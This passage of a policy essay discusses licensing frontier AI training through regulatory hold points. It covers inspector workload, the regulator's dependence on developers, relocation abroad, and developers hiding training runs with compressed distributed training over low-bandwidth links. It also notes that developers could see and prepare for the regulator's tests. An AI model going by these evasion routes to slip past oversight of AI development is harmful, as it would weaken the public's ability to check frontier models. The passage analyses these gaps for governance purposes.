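The timing above holds only if somebody is available to read each application. Suppose, as a demanding case, that one company had 30 covered models a year and each needed six permissions. The regulator would receive 180 applications a year from that company. If each took three months, the regulator would be working on about 45 at any time.

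With two full consents and four ten-day agreements for each model, the number of inspectors needed falls to about 18. It might fall much further if several models from one training run could share the early permissions. Whether inspectors are skilled enough to challenge the developer matters more than how many there are. ONR has specialists in established fields such as civil engineering, but the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them.

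In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment. It warns in a separate policy essay that AI may soon outpace the institutions responsible for governing it. OpenAI would benefit from a regulator that worked quickly, but its warning is still reasonable.

A regulator could charge developers for its work, require them to provide computing time for its tests, and use embedded evaluators as extra staff. It could also check only a sample of each developer's work, as ONR does. Each of these measures makes the regulator more dependent on the companies. Computing time is a particular problem because a developer could see which tests the regulator was running and prepare for them. A new regulator would be wise to start with hold points at a few stages and assess those properly before adding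 more. Training with tools and internal deployment would be sensible first choices, since existing rules mostly leave both to the developer.

### Would developers leave or hide?

A company that disliked the holds might train its models in another country. Britain would find the holds especially hard to enforce alone, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. It could delay a model's release to British users, but not a training run abroad.

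A government can partly answer this by applying the same condition to any developer that sells in its market, and by refusing to allow a model's release if the company cannot show how it trained the model. This works better for a large market than a small one. The United States would be in the strongest position, because several of the leading companies are based there and it already controls exports of advanced chips.

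Some developers might instead hide their training runs. Regulators have generally assumed that a frontier run needs a large data centre, which is hard to conceal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines methods that compress the data chips send to one another, so that smaller groups of chips in different places can train one model together. In theory, these groups could use connections of under 100 megabits per second, compared with more than 400 gigabits per second in a modern data centre. Even if inspectors found one of the sites, they might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger run.

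Developers still prefer to concentrate their chips, and a large company with thousands of employees would find it hard to keep an illegal training run secret. A smaller group or a foreign government is therefore more likely to evade the holds than the companies that now lead the field are. The holds would then be incomplete, but they would still cover the models that most people use.

Competition between countries is a harder problem. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A government that shared his view might tell its regulator to release a hold on an unsafe model because a rival country was catching up. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, and he welcomed a new government hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side could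 use the hotline to report an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other was holding back its own models.
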